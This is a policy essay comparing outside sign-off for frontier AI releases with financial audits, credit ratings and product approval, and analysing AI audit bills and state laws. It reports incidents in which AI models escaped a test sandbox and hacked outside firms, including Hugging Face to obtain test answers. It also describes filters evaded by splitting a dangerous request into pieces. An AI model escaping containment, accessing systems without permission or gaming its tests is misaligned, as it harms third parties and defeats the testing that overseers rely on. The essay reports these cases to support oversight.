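# Third-party sign-off for frontier AI releases, compared with financial audits and credit ratings

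## What a third-party sign-off is, in finance and in AI

A third-party sign-off is a formal favorable opinion from an outside body that a law, a contract or a market treats as a condition for going ahead. In finance, public companies need an outside accounting firm's opinion on their annual accounts, and many bonds carry a grade from a credit-rating agency. Lawmakers, researchers and some AI companies now want outside bodies to examine the most capable new AI models and vouch for them in a similar way. The strictest version, known as a release gate, would make it illegal to release a model before it received the sign-off. Most current bills would instead require developers to let outsiders assess their models or safety practices, but leave the release decision to the developer.

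### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, the kind behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Laws often define the category by computing power, which a developer can count. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill from July, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, including any later fine-tuning. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) prefer to define it by capability in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January paper on how outside assessment could work. They count a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general tests, because they think capability tracks risk more closely than computing power does. The two definitions can classify the same model differently. A developer that trains very efficiently might match the leading models and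 stay under the bill's threshold, while a large old model would remain above it long after newer models had surpassed it.

Release means making a model available to people outside the developer. The bill has a sensible exception for outsiders who receive a model mainly to help develop or evaluate it, so an evaluator could work on a model for weeks before it counts as released. Internal use is what the developer does with the model itself, such as having it write code or run experiments. It matters here because a model can cause harm before it is released. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, to get the answers to the test they were taking (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026, *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*). One of those models was still in testing, so a sign-off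 required only at release would not have stopped it.

An evaluator is any outside body that tests a model or examines a developer's safety practices. It may be a nonprofit, a commercial assurance firm or a government office such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Commerce Department that tests frontier models.

A safety framework is a developer's written rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the usual procedure. Company staff first test whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as the ability to give substantial help with a biological weapon. If it has, the company adds safeguards, tests them, and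 decides for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Four jobs that go by the name of audit

People use the word "audit" for at least four different jobs, and a law that requires one will not necessarily produce the others. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the civil-liberties group CDT, describes the current US proposals, which range from audits of particular uses of AI to government approval before release.

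Suppose a developer has built an AI model called Heron. Under the developer's framework, if a model can guide someone with ordinary scientific training through the hard steps of making a dangerous pathogen, the company will not release it until filters reliably block such requests. In the company's own tests, Heron is just capable enough for this rule to apply. The company adds filters, tests them, and concludes that the remaining risk is low.

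The first outsider is a compliance auditor, who reads the framework and checks whether the company followed it. The auditor checks whether staff ran the biology tests that the framework lists, whether they tested the version of Heron that will ship, and whether the right executive approved the result. The auditor works from records and interviews, and may never type a question into Heron. A company that passes has followed its own rules, but those rules could still be bad.

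Biologists and security specialists then test Heron with methods they choose themselves. The Frontier Model Forum separates this from confirming the developer's work, because an independent method can expose a weakness that rerunning the company's tests would miss. For example, the testers might find that the filters stop direct requests but fail when a user breaks a request into small, innocent-looking pieces. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares confirming the developer's work to auditing a company's paperwork, and independent testing to crash-testing the product. Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for licensed private verifiers, also relays OpenAI's warning that what a model can do depends on the tools and software around it, so testing the bare model is like crash-testing an engine without the car.

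The testers now have a measurement, but somebody still has to judge whether Heron is too dangerous. That means weighing the hole in the filters against how many people would try to exploit it, what practical obstacles they would still face, and how quickly the company would notice. A real case shows that this judgment can differ from the result of checking the company's evidence. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR found that a staff survey behind the argument was weak evidence, partly because the sample was small, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the company's evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence that included its own tests of the model.

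This third job also requires a value judgment. The standard in the U.S. House of Representatives bill is whether a developer has reduced risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, and laboratory results alone can't settle that. In the Heron example, the evaluator decides that the risk will be tolerable once the company repairs the filters.

The company fixes them. Three sets of outsiders have now reported favorable findings on Heron, but none of them has decided that it may be released. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) describes audits as producing information for others to act on. A release gate would keep Heron inside the company until an outsider approved it. Without one, executives read the reports and decide for themselves, and they could release Heron over an evaluator's objection.

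Approval can also be given with little of the earlier work done. In June 2026 the Trump administration effectively restricted Anthropic's most capable models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, which ARI's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* describes as a de facto licensing scheme. The policy writer Dean Ball objected in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that nobody knew the requirements for a license, apparently including the officials who were giving or withholding permission. Heron's developer would have needed permission to release the model, with no published requirements to meet.

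### Three older kinds of outside judge

In a financial audit, an accounting firm examines a company's accounts for a past period. It tests a sample of the records and signs an opinion on whether the accounts present the company's finances fairly under accounting standards. Investors and lenders rely on that opinion. It does not cover the quality of the business, so a company that loses money all year can still receive a clean opinion if it reports the losses properly. Brundage and colleagues find the richest parallels for AI in financial auditing, partly because auditors have long examined highly sensitive records without making them public. They also point to a persistent "expectations gap", in which the public takes an audit as a guarantee against fraud but auditors mean something more modest.

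A credit rating is an agency's graded opinion of how likely a borrower, or a particular bond, is to default. Bond buyers rely on it because few of them can study every borrower. A low grade usually makes borrowing more expensive but doesn't prevent it. The borrower normally chooses and pays the agency, which is called the issuer-pays model. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, present this model as a warning and regard it as the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators.

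In government product approval, public officials make the judgment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a manufacturer's evidence on a new drug and decides whether the company may sell it, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs. Patients and passengers rely on those decisions. Kahn (2026) notes in *A FINRA for AI?* that many countries' drug regulators also lean heavily on the FDA's conclusions. Product approval is the clearest model for a release gate because the favorable judgment is also the permission to sell. The United States made approval mandatory for drugs only after a sulfanilamide medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937.

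### Why publishing the evidence is not enough

All these arrangements respond to the same problem, which is that the seller knows more than outsiders do. Managers know the state of the books before investors do, and an AI developer knows how it trained a model, what the tests found and which incidents it hasn't disclosed. Brundage and colleagues argue that making the developer publish this information would solve only part of the problem, because some details are legitimately confidential and others mean little without expert interpretation. Developers also raise confidentiality. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that some of its safety information could help malicious actors. For example, an evaluator needs to see the method for getting past Heron's filters, but nobody should post it online. Anthropic adds that other information, such as details of computing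 power and training, is commercially sensitive.

Confidentiality also gives a company room to choose its words. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly but had not yet doubled the pace. The company expressed more uncertainty in a fuller text that it kept private. Its best guess was a speedup of slightly under two times, which it suspected was too high, but it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was consistent with these numbers, but only readers with access to the private text could tell how close the estimate was to two.

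If buyers can't distinguish a careful developer from a careless one, the careful one is at a disadvantage, because it pays for safety work while its rival makes the same claims for less. Economists call this adverse selection, and Brundage and colleagues expect it in AI markets without credible outside checks. They also have some evidence that such checks find problems, since government testers in the US and UK identified safety flaws that developers then fixed before release. Freedman and Hadfield argue that the public learned of the 2026 hacking incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. That slightly overstates the OpenAI case, since Hugging Face's own security team had noticed the intrusion. It fits Anthropic's case better, because the company found break-ins by its models at three outside firms only when it reviewed its records months later.

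Bringing in an evaluator leaves outsiders with a similar problem, because they must now judge the evaluator's work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes an evaluator that accepts a narrow scope and issues a favorable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai's firm sells assessments of this kind and has an interest in stricter rules for competitors, but the worry is sound. After the compliance auditor's visit, for example, Heron's developer could truthfully have announced that it had passed an independent audit, even though no one had yet tested the filters. Desai criticizes the White House accord of September 29, 2026, in which AI companies promised to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. The accord does not define who qualifies or what independence requires.

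### Who makes the comparison, and why

Almost everyone in this debate favors a precedent, and the choice usually reflects how much power they want the outside reviewer to have. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July which precedents the heads of three leading developers favored. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted an equivalent of the FAA, with the power from the start to block a release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred a model like FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees US stockbrokers, with voluntary reviews that might later become compulsory. Sam Altman of OpenAI looked to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Campaigners tend to prefer the accountancy model. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes AI auditors acting "like financial accounting firms".

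Some of these comparisons imply stricter oversight than the policy they are used to support. Freedman and Hadfield cite Boeing, drug companies and audited public companies in support of the FRONTIER Act. Aircraft and drugs need approval before release, but the bill would not make an AI release wait for an evaluator's approval. Critics also draw on finance. Amodei likened evaluators working inside AI companies to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges (2026) replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR's staff would probably fail the independence rules for accountants.

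The most thorough comparison is still the January paper by Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for organizations that carry out such assessments. They compared AI practice as of December 2025 with food safety, consumer product testing, aviation, penetration testing (hired attacks on a company's computer systems) and financial auditing, and found that AI assessments lacked features standard in those fields. Most evaluators had no more access to a model than an ordinary customer did. They worked under one-off, confidential contracts and assessed systems at a single point in time, though the companies kept changing them afterward. They looked mainly at models and seldom at how companies made safety decisions. Participation was voluntary, and evaluators depended on the developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

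In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access, far more than most evaluators had when the paper appeared. Evaluators' dependence on goodwill has changed less. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors they select. That overlooks government testers but describes most of the field. The January paper proposes deeper and more regular auditing, at several levels of assurance. Its definition of auditing includes verifying a developer's claims and evaluating the developer's systems and practices against standards, but not giving permission to release.

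Time and money could probably close many of these gaps, but the subject matter of the opinion may be a harder problem. A financial auditor reviews a finished year against detailed standards for how a company should record what happened. A rating agency forecasts one kind of event, whether a borrower pays what it owes, and anyone can later count how many borrowers in each grade defaulted. An evaluator who signed off on Heron would be giving an opinion about harm from whatever very large numbers of people, and other software, might do with it. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) acknowledges that forecasting how people will use or misuse an AI system is difficult, and that there is little agreement about which risks matter most. Brundage and colleagues also warn that changes to a model or the software around it can make an accurate finding misleading within days or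 weeks. Auditors and rating agencies can put their names to an opinion partly because the question they answer is narrow. It isn't clear how an evaluator could narrow the question about Heron as much without leaving out the uses that worry people most.

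## How audit opinions and credit ratings gain legal force

Audit opinions and credit ratings are private judgments with no legal force of their own. Securities law gave audit opinions legal force by making acceptable audited accounts a condition of selling shares to the public. Ratings gained it less directly, when regulators wrote them into rules on what banks, brokers and investment funds could hold. A company could still sell a bond without a good rating, but many of the usual buyers could not easily own it.

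### From the books to the opinion

Suppose a scooter maker called Larch wants to sell shares to the public. Its managers prepare the accounts and remain responsible for them. The auditor, who must be independent of the company, is responsible only for giving an opinion on them. This division of work comes from *AS 1000* (2024), a standard issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB sets the standards for auditors of US public companies under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

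The auditor aims for reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. Under the standard, this is a high level of assurance but not certainty. The auditor reaches it by collecting enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong opinion appropriately low. The standard gives no percentage for that risk.

Auditors seldom check every transaction, because the time and cost would usually outweigh the harm that a sampling error might do. Say Larch's customers owe it $1 million on 1,000 invoices. The auditor picks every twentieth invoice and finds that Larch overstated those 50 by $3,000 in total. Since the sample is one-twentieth of the invoices, the auditor projects an overstatement of $60,000 across the account. If the largest error the auditor can tolerate is $50,000, the auditor can't accept the balance without more work or a correction. The figures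 come from illustrations in PCAOB's *AS 2315*, which also warns that sampling the recorded items will never turn up one that the company left out. An auditor looking for missing sales might therefore start from the shipping documents instead.

The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) defines an error as material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that it would matter to a reasonable person. Companies and auditors had often treated any error under 5 percent as immaterial. The SEC's staff accepted this rule of thumb only as a first step, because a much smaller error can turn a loss into a profit or trigger a manager's bonus.

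Managers have also stretched the rule in the other direction. In *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, Acito, Burks and Johnson studied companies' correspondence with the SEC about errors in their accounts. In most cases, managers called an error immaterial even though it exceeded 5 percent of earnings, often by a large margin. The SEC had asked about these errors, so they may not be typical. Still, they show that there is much room to argue about what "material" means, even though courts and accountants have spent decades defining it.

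### Four opinions, of which the law accepts one

The auditor then issues one of four opinions. The PCAOB's *AS 3105* (2017) defines the three unfavorable kinds, and the SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017) explains how each would affect Larch's plans.

| Opinion | What the auditor concludes | Can Larch use it to sell shares to the public? |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified, or "clean" | The accounts are fair in all material respects | Yes |
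| Qualified | The accounts are fair except for a stated problem | No, unless the SEC's staff grants a rare waiver |
| Adverse | The accounts are not fair | No |
| Disclaimer | The auditor can't give an opinion | No |

An auditor can give several kinds of opinion, but the SEC treats each one as either a pass or a fail. Suppose Larch leaves some lease obligations out of its debts. The auditor could report that the accounts are fair except for the leases, and a careful investor could adjust for them. The SEC staff would still reject the filing and require Larch to correct the accounts, because they presume that accounts that break the accounting rules are misleading, even if a footnote explains the departure.

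Auditors have leverage to get access to clients' records because they can disclaim an opinion, meaning they decline to give one. They should ordinarily do so when a client significantly restricts their work, and the client then can't use its accounts to sell shares to the public. Most AI evaluators lack this leverage, since a developer that turns them away can release its model anyway.

### What the law makes conditional

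In the *Securities Act of 1933* (GovInfo, 2023), Congress made it generally unlawful to sell a security to the public unless a registration statement is in effect. That statement must include a balance sheet and a profit-and-loss statement certified by an independent accountant. Larch therefore can't lawfully sell its shares without the auditor's opinion, even though the auditor has no power to forbid the sale. The requirement continues after the sale. If a later annual report carries an unacceptable opinion, the SEC treats the report as late, and the company can lose access to a simpler form for registering new shares.

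The opinion must also come from an auditor registered with the PCAOB. Otherwise the SEC treats the accounts as unaudited, however good the work was. In 2024 the SEC permanently suspended the audit firm BF Borgers over deficient work that had gone into more than 1,500 filings. Its clients could no longer include its reports in new filings and needed another auditor to audit every year they had to present.

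A clean opinion covers only how Larch reports its results, not whether it is a good investment. Even serious doubt about Larch's survival would not necessarily stop the share sale. The auditor would add a going-concern paragraph, which leaves the opinion itself unchanged under PCAOB's *AS 3101*. Larch would have to prominently disclose its difficulties and present a viable plan for at least the next 12 months. The plan could rely on money from the share sale, even if Larch would probably fail without it, as long as Larch disclosed the minimum it needed to raise.

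The SEC doesn't approve the investment either. Under section 23 of the Securities Act, an effective registration does not mean that the commission has judged the security's merits or even found the registration statement accurate, and it is illegal to tell a buyer otherwise. Lawmakers could usefully adopt a similar rule for AI, making it illegal for a developer to advertise that its model passed a narrow review as proof that the model is safe.

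Audits deal partly with the future, which makes them somewhat similar to AI evaluations. If the audited company is being sued, for example, nobody can know at the time of the audit how the case will end. Management estimates the effect, or explains why it can't, and the auditor judges whether the available evidence supports that analysis. If it does, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) ordinarily allows a clean opinion. An AI evaluator could give a similar opinion on a developer's risk estimate without making its own forecast. The estimate might still prove badly wrong, and the public might well blame the evaluator.

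When the PCAOB proposed its new general standard, the audit firm Grant Thornton objected that the text could widen the expectations gap, the difference between what the public expects of an audit and what an audit provides. Audit firms have an interest in promising less, but the gap has persisted through a century of public audits.

### How a rating became a rule

Investors originally bought credit ratings to help them choose bonds. In the 1930s, US bank regulators discouraged banks from holding bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative, and later restricted them from doing so. The SEC's 1975 revision of Rule 15c3-1, its capital rule for brokers, shaped the modern ratings industry.

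A broker must hold enough capital to absorb losses on the securities it owns. When calculating its capital under the rule, it deducts a percentage, called a haircut, from each security's value. Bonds qualified for smaller haircuts if at least two "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations" placed them in one of their four highest categories. Under a later version of the rule, the haircut on these bonds ranged from 2 to 9 percent, depending on how soon they matured, while many other bonds had a 15 percent haircut. For a broker holding $100 million of long-term bonds, qualifying ratings could reduce the deduction from $15 million to $9 million.

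The broker could still buy the lower-rated bond, but owning it tied up more capital. A later SEC rule was stricter, limiting money-market funds largely to short-term debt with top ratings. A borrower could therefore lose some of its buyers after a downgrade, even if none of them believed the agency's reasoning. As with audit opinions, the rules turned a graded judgment into a cutoff. The lowest investment grade and the highest speculative grade might differ only slightly in credit risk, but some institutions could hold only bonds with the first.

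Because the 1975 rule did not define "nationally recognized," the SEC's staff also gained the power to decide whose ratings counted. Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch were the first to gain recognition. Newcomers had to seek a letter from the staff, with no formal application process, until Congress created a registration system in 2006.

### The regulatory-license argument

The law professor Frank Partnoy made the best-known criticism of this arrangement in his 1999 paper *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* He argued that the agencies had come to sell "regulatory licenses". A high rating gave a borrower access to buyers whom the rules would otherwise bar from holding its debt or penalize for doing so, so the rating was worth paying for even if it contained no new information. In an ordinary market, an agency with a poor record would lose its reputation and then its customers,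 but customers still needed the ratings once regulators required them.

Partnoy pointed out that the rating agencies had grown far more profitable since the mid-1970s, but he saw little sign that their ratings had become more informative. He thought bond prices already contained much of the same information and changed sooner. The history alone does not prove his case, because bond markets also grew enormously and the agencies had begun charging borrowers instead of investors. The ratings also carried some information, since lower-rated borrowers have defaulted much more often over the long run.

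*Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?* (2010), by the economists Darren Kisgen and Philip Strahan, isolated the legal effect more cleanly by studying the SEC's 2003 recognition of a fourth agency, Dominion Bond Rating Service. Investors could already read Dominion's ratings, so recognition changed the ratings' legal status without giving anyone new information about the borrowers. Bond yields then moved in the direction of Dominion's ratings. A borrower's cost of debt fell by about 0.39 percentage points, or $390,000 a year on $100 million of debt, for each notch that Dominion rated it higher than the other agencies did. The effect was larger near the investment-grade cutoff, as Partnoy's theory would predict.

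This is good evidence that recognition was financially valuable. It doesn't show that recognition made the ratings worse, which is the more serious part of Partnoy's charge and is harder to test. Congress nevertheless concluded from the agencies' errors on mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis that regulators had relied too much on ratings.

### What Congress removed, and what stayed

Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required every federal agency to review its rules for reliance on credit ratings, remove that reliance, and substitute another standard of creditworthiness. The agencies had one year to complete the review, but rewriting the rules took much longer. The regulator of national banks changed its investment rules in 2012, and the SEC adopted a replacement for the rating test in its 1975 capital rule at the end of 2013. The SEC did not remove ratings from Regulation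 M, which governs trading around securities offerings, until 2023.

The replacement standards generally make the institution judge the credit for itself. A national bank, for example, must determine that a bond's issuer has adequate capacity to pay, with a low risk of default. It may still consult a rating, but it can no longer defend a purchase merely by pointing to one. A small bank with few analysts will probably still give ratings a lot of weight, though, and Partnoy argued in a 2017 paper, *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings*, that heavy reliance on them had survived the reform.

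The section did not apply to much of that reliance. State insurance regulators still use ratings to set capital requirements for many of the bonds that insurers own. The international Basel standards also allow the use of ratings in calculating a bank's required capital. Under this method, a loan to a top-rated company counts at 20 percent of its value, and a loan to one of the lowest-rated companies counts at 150 percent. The European Union applies a version of these rules.

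Ratings also remained in private contracts. An investment fund may promise clients that it will hold only investment-grade bonds, and a lender may demand more collateral after a downgrade. When the agencies downgraded the insurer AIG in September 2008, its contracts obliged it to hand over billions of dollars. No regulator had ordered those payments, so repealing a federal rule would not have cancelled them.

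### Three routes for an AI sign-off

Congress could give an AI sign-off direct legal force by making it unlawful to release a frontier model without a favorable opinion from a registered evaluator, much as it did for public share sales in 1933. But a close copy of the securities rule would be weaker than it sounds, because it would only require accurate disclosure. Larch can satisfy its auditor by describing its losses correctly, even if it keeps losing money. If the same rule applied to Heron, the invented model whose filters fail when a user splits a dangerous request into pieces, the developer could publish a report admitting the weakness, an evaluator would confirm that the report was accurate, and the release could proceed.

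Disclosure works reasonably well for shares because an investor who reads about Larch's losses can decide not to buy, but people whom a pathogen might harm can't opt out of Heron's release. A required sign-off meant to protect them would need to include an opinion that the risk was acceptable. That goes beyond what an auditor gives and is closer to the FDA's judgment on a drug. Lawmakers who cite audits as a precedent should say whether they want an auditor's kind of opinion or a judgment that the risk is acceptable.

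They would also have to decide how to treat a mixed result, such as a finding that Heron's safeguards are adequate except against one kind of attack. If the law followed the SEC's practice, that finding would block release until the developer fixed the problem. This is strict, but it prevents a developer from hiding the exception in a long report. Congress could also vary the depth of review, as the Securities Act does for small crowdfunding offers. Under the tiers Congress wrote, a company raising up to $100,000 could have its chief executive certify the accounts, one raising up to $500,000 needed an independent accountant's review, and larger offers needed a full audit. A similar scale for AI could reserve the most expensive evaluations for the most capable models, though capability is much harder to measure than the size of an offer.

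Other rules could refer to an evaluator's opinion without making it illegal to release a model that lacks one. A procurement rule might allow federal agencies to buy only models with a favorable opinion from a recognized evaluator, or bank supervisors might expect the same of the models that banks use. This would probably be easier to enact than a ban. It would also recreate the conditions that Partnoy described, because developers would need the opinion whether or not anyone learned anything from it, and every evaluator on the official list would have guaranteed demand. The slow removal of ratings from federal rules suggests that such references are much easier to add than to remove. At a minimum, a procurement rule should include published criteria for recognizing evaluators and expire unless renewed. Even then, it would not affect developers that don't want to sell to the government.

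Customers, lenders and insurers could also demand a sign-off even if no law required one. Most companies on the New York Stock Exchange already had outside audits before Congress required them. Contracts can still add to the legal penalty for a bad opinion. Audit Analytics wrote in 2016 that anything other than a clean opinion could have put the drug company Valeant in default on substantial loans. A hospital group could refuse to buy Heron without an evaluator's report, and an insurer could charge more to cover a developer that had none.

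This kind of demand can arrive quickly, and the people paying for the model can ask for exactly the assurance they need, but they mostly need protection for themselves. Valeant's lenders cared about its accounts because their money was at stake. A hospital buying Heron will want to know whether it gives doctors wrong answers, but has much less reason to pay for a test of whether a stranger could use the model to make a pathogen. An insurer covering the developer's liability would care about that stranger's victims, but only up to the amount a court could make the developer pay and the policy would cover.

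## What AI laws and bills would have evaluators do

AI laws and bills differ most in what happens after an evaluator finds a problem. Most fall between two extremes. One new California law lets a developer ignore the finding, or never hire an evaluator at all. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, proposes a mandatory review of every frontier model and a ban on releasing any that fail.

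| What an adverse finding leads to | Where | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing automatic | California's SB 813; Connecticut's pilot program | Enacted |
| Public disclosure | Annual audits under the FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress |
| A report to government | Six-monthly assessments under the FRONTIER Act; the EU's code of practice | Bill; voluntary code in use |
| An emergency order | Referrals under the FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress |
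| A court case | June draft of the Great American AI Act; Anthropic's draft bill | Drafts |
| A ban on release | Anthropic's June framework; Third Way's proposal | Proposals |

### Voluntary verification and liability shields

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), directs a state agency to write criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), private auditors that the state recognizes as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems. Developers don't have to hire an IVO before releasing a model. Each IVO must file an annual report with the state, but the report covers its methods, governance and funding, not its findings at particular companies. If an IVO discovered that Heron's filters fail when a user splits up a dangerous request, the developer could still release the model.

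An earlier version of SB 813 offered developers a partial liability shield as an incentive to have their AI models certified, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Private bodies designated by the state attorney general would have certified the models. If a certified model injured someone and the victim sued, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care. The victim could still have won, but only with enough evidence to overcome that presumption.

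Supporters of a shield argue that few companies will volunteer for an expensive inspection unless they get something in return. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, says incentives such as legal clarity, market advantage and access to insurance could draw companies in. Fathom would keep verification voluntary only for ordinary harms to people and property, and make it compulsory for catastrophic risks.

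The case against a shield resembles Partnoy's complaint about credit ratings. A developer would want the certificate for its value in court, even if nobody learned anything from the inspection, and would have reason to seek the least demanding certifier. If the inspection was careless, the victim would bear part of the loss despite having no say in choosing the inspector.

The legislature dropped the shield, and under the enacted law an audit's use of a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Heron's developer could show the court its audit, and the victim could answer that the auditor never tested the filters. This seems a sensible compromise, because a thorough audit should help the developer more than a narrow one, but it also gives developers much less reason to sign up.

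A California Assembly committee analysis of a mid-2026 version of the bill describes two sets of state standards for AI systems, one for complying with the law and a more demanding one for going beyond it. The enacted law drops this scheme and focuses on evaluators' qualifications.

A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors more strictly. From January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts audits of compliance with state AI law must first join a public registry, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors may not negotiate for a job with a client during the audit, and can lose their registration for breaking the rules. Neither law requires developers to have an audit. The "California's new audit requirements" mentioned in StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) apply to auditors.

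Connecticut authorized a voluntary pilot program in May 2026. As Fathom describes it, the state sets safety outcomes, independent experts verify whether a product meets them, and participating companies earn a trusted signal for the market. A company whose product failed would presumably not get the signal but could still sell the product. Virginia has so far only ordered a study of the idea.

### State laws on disclosure

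California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that the law leaves companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence because they hold much of the technical expertise, while giving government bodies the means to check their claims. An earlier version of the bill would also have required independent audits from 2030. A California Assembly committee analysis lists the removal of that requirement among the concessions to the bill's opponents.

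New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, followed a similar path. The version the legislature first passed would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer would have judged the risk itself, and the state attorney general could have sued if the developer judged badly. Amendments that Hochul negotiated removed the ban and made the law much closer to California's.

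AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups these two laws with a third, from Illinois, as measures on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, in July 2026. It goes further than the other two on outside checks, requiring major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop.

### The FRONTIER Act's tiers and annual audit

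The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, would create a national audit requirement and add a second, deeper review for the largest companies. It sorts developers into three tiers. The lowest includes anyone who has trained, or started training, a model above the bill's computing threshold. These developers must publish a report on each new model by the day they release it. The middle tier covers those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. They must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year. Only companies in the top tier need an IVO, and these have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period.

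A developer has to meet both the revenue test and the spending test to enter a tier. A startup that had spent $15 billion on AI but earned only $2 billion would not need an IVO, even if it had the most capable model in the world. A lab inside a large corporation is more likely to qualify, because the bill counts the revenue and spending of affiliates. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. That restriction is odd because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power.

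The annual audit checks whether the developer followed its own framework. The developer must post a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, so an adverse finding becomes public. The developer must also send the redacted copy to the Commerce Department and the US attorney general. An adverse finding could lead to a penalty, because the bill legally requires the developer to follow its framework. If Heron's developer had promised to run certain biology tests and then skipped them, the attorney general could sue for up to $1 million a day and ask a judge to order compliance.

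A company could use this duty to bind itself by promising in its framework to release no model without an outside evaluator's approval. Breaking that promise would then be illegal. But a company that expects the government to enforce its promises has a reason to promise less.

A developer could also change the promises in its framework. The bill requires developers to publicly justify any significant change, but gives them up to 30 days after the change to do so. Heron's developer could therefore relax its rule, release the model the next day and publish its justification weeks later. The Commerce Department would write minimum requirements for frameworks, and the bill's effect would depend heavily on how demanding those were.

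### Assessments every six months

An IVO would assess whether the framework and the company's other safety practices meet the bill's test, which weighs benefits against catastrophic risk. It would have access to the company's staff, systems and unredacted records, and its work would cover models the company uses only internally.

The IVO decides how often to report, but must report at least once every six months. It sends each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't delay the department's copy. The report must list any weaknesses, recommend corrections and describe any limits on the IVO's access.

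The developer then has 14 days to tell the IVO what it has done or plans to do about the recommendations. The IVO has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer must send the department a summary that includes this opinion, and publish a redacted version of the report.

This opinion is the bill's closest equivalent to an auditor's signature, but an unfavorable one has a much weaker effect. An adverse audit opinion would stop Larch's share sale. When an IVO finds a developer's response inadequate, the developer has to report the opinion to the government. The bill sets penalties for refusing to hire an IVO, denying it access or failing to file the required reports, but does not list rejecting an IVO's advice as a violation. The department's regulations might strengthen the opinion's effect, because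 they must cover when corrective action is mandatory, but the bill doesn't make clear whether this applies to developers or to the IVOs themselves.

The penalties for obstruction are substantial, at least for the smallest companies in the top tier. A company with revenue of $5 billion over three years earns about $4.6 million a day, so a fine of $1 million a day would take more than a fifth of its revenue. For a company with ten times the revenue, it would take about 2 percent.

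### A release between two reports

The six-month schedule does not depend on when models are ready for release. Suppose the system is running in 2030 and Heron's developer is in the top tier. The IVO's January report finds the developer's practices broadly adequate and recommends a few corrections. The developer releases Heron in April.

| Date in 2030 | Event | Deadline in the bill |
|---|---|---|
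| January 10 | The IVO files its regular report | At least every six months |
| January 24 | The developer replies | 14 days |
| January 31 | The IVO gives its opinion on the reply | 7 days |
| February 9 | The developer reports to the Commerce Department and publishes the redacted assessment | 30 days after the IVO's report |
| April 6 | The developer releases Heron and publishes its own report on the model | None |
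| April 20 | The IVO discovers the hole in Heron's filters | None |
| April 23 | The IVO refers the case to the Secretary of Commerce, if the risk is imminent | 72 hours |
| April 27 | The IVO files a supplemental report, if its earlier findings no longer hold | 7 days |
| July 10 | The next regular report is due | Six months |

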